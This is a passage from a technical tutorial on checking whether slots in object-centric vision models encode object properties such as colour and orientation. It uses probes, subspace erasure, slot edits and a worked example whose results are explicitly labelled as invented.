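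The next step is to decode the erased slot together with the unchanged slots of the other objects, run the downstream task, and compare both results with those from erasing random subspaces of the same dimension. This control may be too weak for slots, because two random directions in a 64-dimensional slot carry on average 3% of its variance, while the two directions for orientation might carry 15%. A stricter control removes directions that carry as much variance as the erased ones but don't predict the property.

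Orientation poses a further difficulty. If a slot stores angles on a circle, their average is the centre, which corresponds to no angle at all. The decoder might respond with a blur simply because the input is unfamiliar. It is safer to replace the component with one from a slot $t$ that encodes the same object at another angle:

$$s' = s + UU^\top(t-s)$$

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) supports this choice. In its tests on language models, methods that remove a property were far less reliable than methods that change it to another value.

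### Conflicting results

If a probe predicts colour well but moving the slot along the probe's weights doesn't change the picture, the decoder may still use colour. For example, a slot might store colour exactly in $s_1$ and with some noise in $s_2$, and the decoder might read only $s_2$. The probe would put all its weight on $s_1$, so editing along its weights would have no effect. Adding the difference between the slots of a red cube and a blue one would change both coordinates and so recolour the cube. If that edit also fails, a further test is to decode the slot of a real blue cube. A blue picture would mean that the decoder gets the colour in a form that neither edit captured.

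Language models show the same mismatch. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that some concepts are present in a model's vectors, but adding their directions has no effect because those directions aren't aligned with the ones the output layer uses.

In the opposite conflict, edits work but a linear probe fails. The explanation depends on whether the same edit works for every object. Suppose that adding one vector $\delta$ to any red object's slot gave exactly the slot that the encoder produces for that object in blue. If red and blue objects were otherwise alike, their mean slots would differ by $\delta$, and by LEACE's theorem a linear probe would beat a constant predictor. So if a linear probe does no better than a constant predictor, a shared edit that turns objects blue must be producing slots that the encoder would not produce, which the decoder still turns into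 ordinary images of blue objects.

The case is different when the edit varies from object to object. In the first section's example, a cube is red when $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. Flipping the sign of $s_1$ always changes the colour, but the flip adds to $s_1$ for some cubes and subtracts from it for others. The colour depends on the product $s_1s_2$, so the next step is a probe with a hidden layer. Huang and colleagues found that most of the binding information in DINOv2's summary vector has this quadratic form.

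Sometimes the probe and the edits both succeed, but a cube's slot also moves when a neighbouring ball changes colour. Multiplying this movement by $U^\top$, where $U$ spans the directions for the cube's colour, gives its component along those directions. If this component is near zero, the slot contains information about the ball, but the reading of the cube's colour is sound. If it is large, the ball is affecting that reading, which should be called leakage only after ruling out reflections.

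When masks are good but task results are poor, the cause may lie outside the slots. Giving the task network the objects' true properties instead of the slots can test this. If the network still does badly, the problem is in the network or the task. If it does well, the next step is to probe the slots for whatever the task requires. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025), probes that predicted an agent's actions from single slots identified the slots that were useful for control. This agreement between probing and control is less surprising than it would be if the probes had predicted colour, because they predicted what the controller had to output.

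In video, a slot can also switch objects. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* uses video slot models because predicting the future depends more on keeping each slot on the same object than on accurate masks in single frames. If the red block moves from slot 2 to slot 5 between frames, a predictor that relies on slot order can fail even if every mask is perfect.

### A worked check for orientation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a slot encodes the orientation of a heart. Every scene contains one heart and one T, and a renderer can rotate each independently to any angle. The object-centric model has slots of 64 numbers and learned only to reconstruct images. The results below are invented. The distances and cosines use slots averaged over random starts.

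| Step | Measurement | Result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find the slot | Movement of the matched slot when the heart is deleted | 3.1 | Other slots: at most 0.2 |
| 2. Probe | $R^2$ of a linear probe for $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ | 0.85 | Untrained encoder: 0.20; shuffled angles: 0.01 |
| 3. Compare rotated pairs | Cosine between quarter turns from the same starting angle | 0.70 | Starting angles 90° apart: 0.03; 180° apart: −0.68 |
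| 4. Edit and decode | Hearts that make a quarter turn with nothing else changed | 150 of 200 | Colour direction of equal length: 2 of 200 |
| 5. Turn the T by 90° | Movement of the heart's slot | 0.5 in total, 0.08 in the orientation subspace | Turning the heart by 90°: 2.5 and 2.1 |
| 6. Erase | Accuracy on "Does the heart point down?" | Falls from 94% to 58% | Other directions with equal variance: 92% |

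Only one slot responds clearly when the heart disappears, so the researcher can continue with that one. If two slots responded, the researcher should join them and test the pair. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* had to do something similar when its model had more than eight slots, because the useful information was then split between two. If all the slots responded about equally, no slot would represent the heart and the inquiry would end.

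The probe scores much higher on the trained encoder than on the untrained one, so training made orientation easier to read. If the two had tied, the architecture alone could explain the score. If only a probe with a hidden layer succeeded, the researcher should skip the shared directions and replace the whole slot with the slot of the same heart at another angle. If every probe failed, the researcher should decode slots of hearts at known angles. Correct pictures would suggest a fault in the probe, its labels or the matching. Otherwise, the inquiry would end without evidence that the slot encodes orientation.

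The hearts in the rotated pairs differ in colour and position. If slots store the angle on a circle, turns whose starting angles differ by $\varphi$ should have a cosine proportional to $\cos\varphi$. The three cosines are close to 0.70, 0 and −0.70, which fits this well. If all three were near zero, the slots might store orientation differently for different hearts, and the researcher should repeat the comparison among hearts of one colour in one place.

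**Edit and decode.** The researcher adds to each heart's slot the average difference for a quarter turn from that heart's starting angle, then decodes the slot. The researcher measures the angles in the decoded pictures with a separate predictor, first checked on unedited reconstructions. If the edited hearts also shifted sideways, the added difference would mix orientation with position, and the researcher would need pairs with better-controlled positions. If the hearts didn't turn at all, the researcher could decode the slots of hearts that had actually turned to see whether the added difference or the decoder was at fault.

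Turning the T moves the heart's slot a little, so there is some leakage. Very little of that movement is in the orientation subspace, where it is 0.08, equivalent to an error of about 3 degrees in the heart's angle. If it were 1.0, we would have to ask whether the slot stores the angle between the two shapes.

**Erase and retest.** The question has balanced answers, so guessing scores 50%. Answering it requires orientation, and the network receives only the slots, so its original 94% accuracy shows that it gets orientation from them somehow. Erasure tests whether it relies on this particular subspace. If accuracy had stayed at 94%, the network might have used a nonlinear remnant or a copy in another slot. Erasing the subspace from every slot would test for a copy. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model, where erasing a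 signal at one word position changed the answer but erasing it at another had no effect.

Finally, the researcher swaps in the orientation component from the same heart turned upside down, and the answer reverses in 176 of 200 scenes. This is better evidence than the drop to 58%, because the swapped slots are closer to those the encoder normally produces.

Together, these results would justify concluding that, in scenes like these, this trained model's slot for a heart encodes the heart's rotation in the image plane, largely in a two-dimensional subspace that hearts of different colours and positions share. They would also justify concluding that both the decoder and this question-answering network use that subspace. These conclusions wouldn't cover other shapes, rotation in depth or other training runs. They also wouldn't imply that the slot has a separate coordinate for orientation, since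 the subspace may combine many coordinates.

### What remains possible on photographs

On photographs without property labels, object masks are enough for several of these steps. With masks, one can match slots to objects, delete an object to see which slots change, or alter a neighbouring object. If a dataset has no masks, a person can draw them for a small test set.

Image processing can also create the pairs for the third step. One can cut out a shoe, turn it by 30 degrees and paste it back, so the change in angle is known even if nobody has decided which way the shoe originally pointed. The same method works for shifts, changes of size and simple changes of colour. The principal axes of the differences between the paired slots can then define the subspace to erase. Gandhi and colleagues moved slots along axes found in this way. Pasting leaves visible edges, so for the control, one should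 cut out the shoe and paste it back without turning it.

Such pairs can't fully replace labels. A probe can learn to predict how far the shoe turned between two images, but not which way a shoe points in a single photograph. Image processing also can't turn a shoe to show its other side, or change leather into rubber. Paired photographs or video of a turning object could fill some of these gaps.

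Researchers can still edit slots when the decoder produces images, but without property labels, people have to judge the results. DINOSAUR's decoder outputs features, so researchers would have to compare its edited output with the features of a photograph that shows the intended change. The task-based score that Singh and colleagues propose works on photographs, but it credits whole slots rather than individual properties.

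Success in simulation may not carry over to real scans. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) probed a world model that has no slots and takes three-dimensional scans as input. In simulation, the model encoded a block's angle better than a rival model did, and its success rate on Push-T was 13 percentage points higher. On real scans, it encoded position with an error of 5.5 centimetres but hardly encoded orientation.
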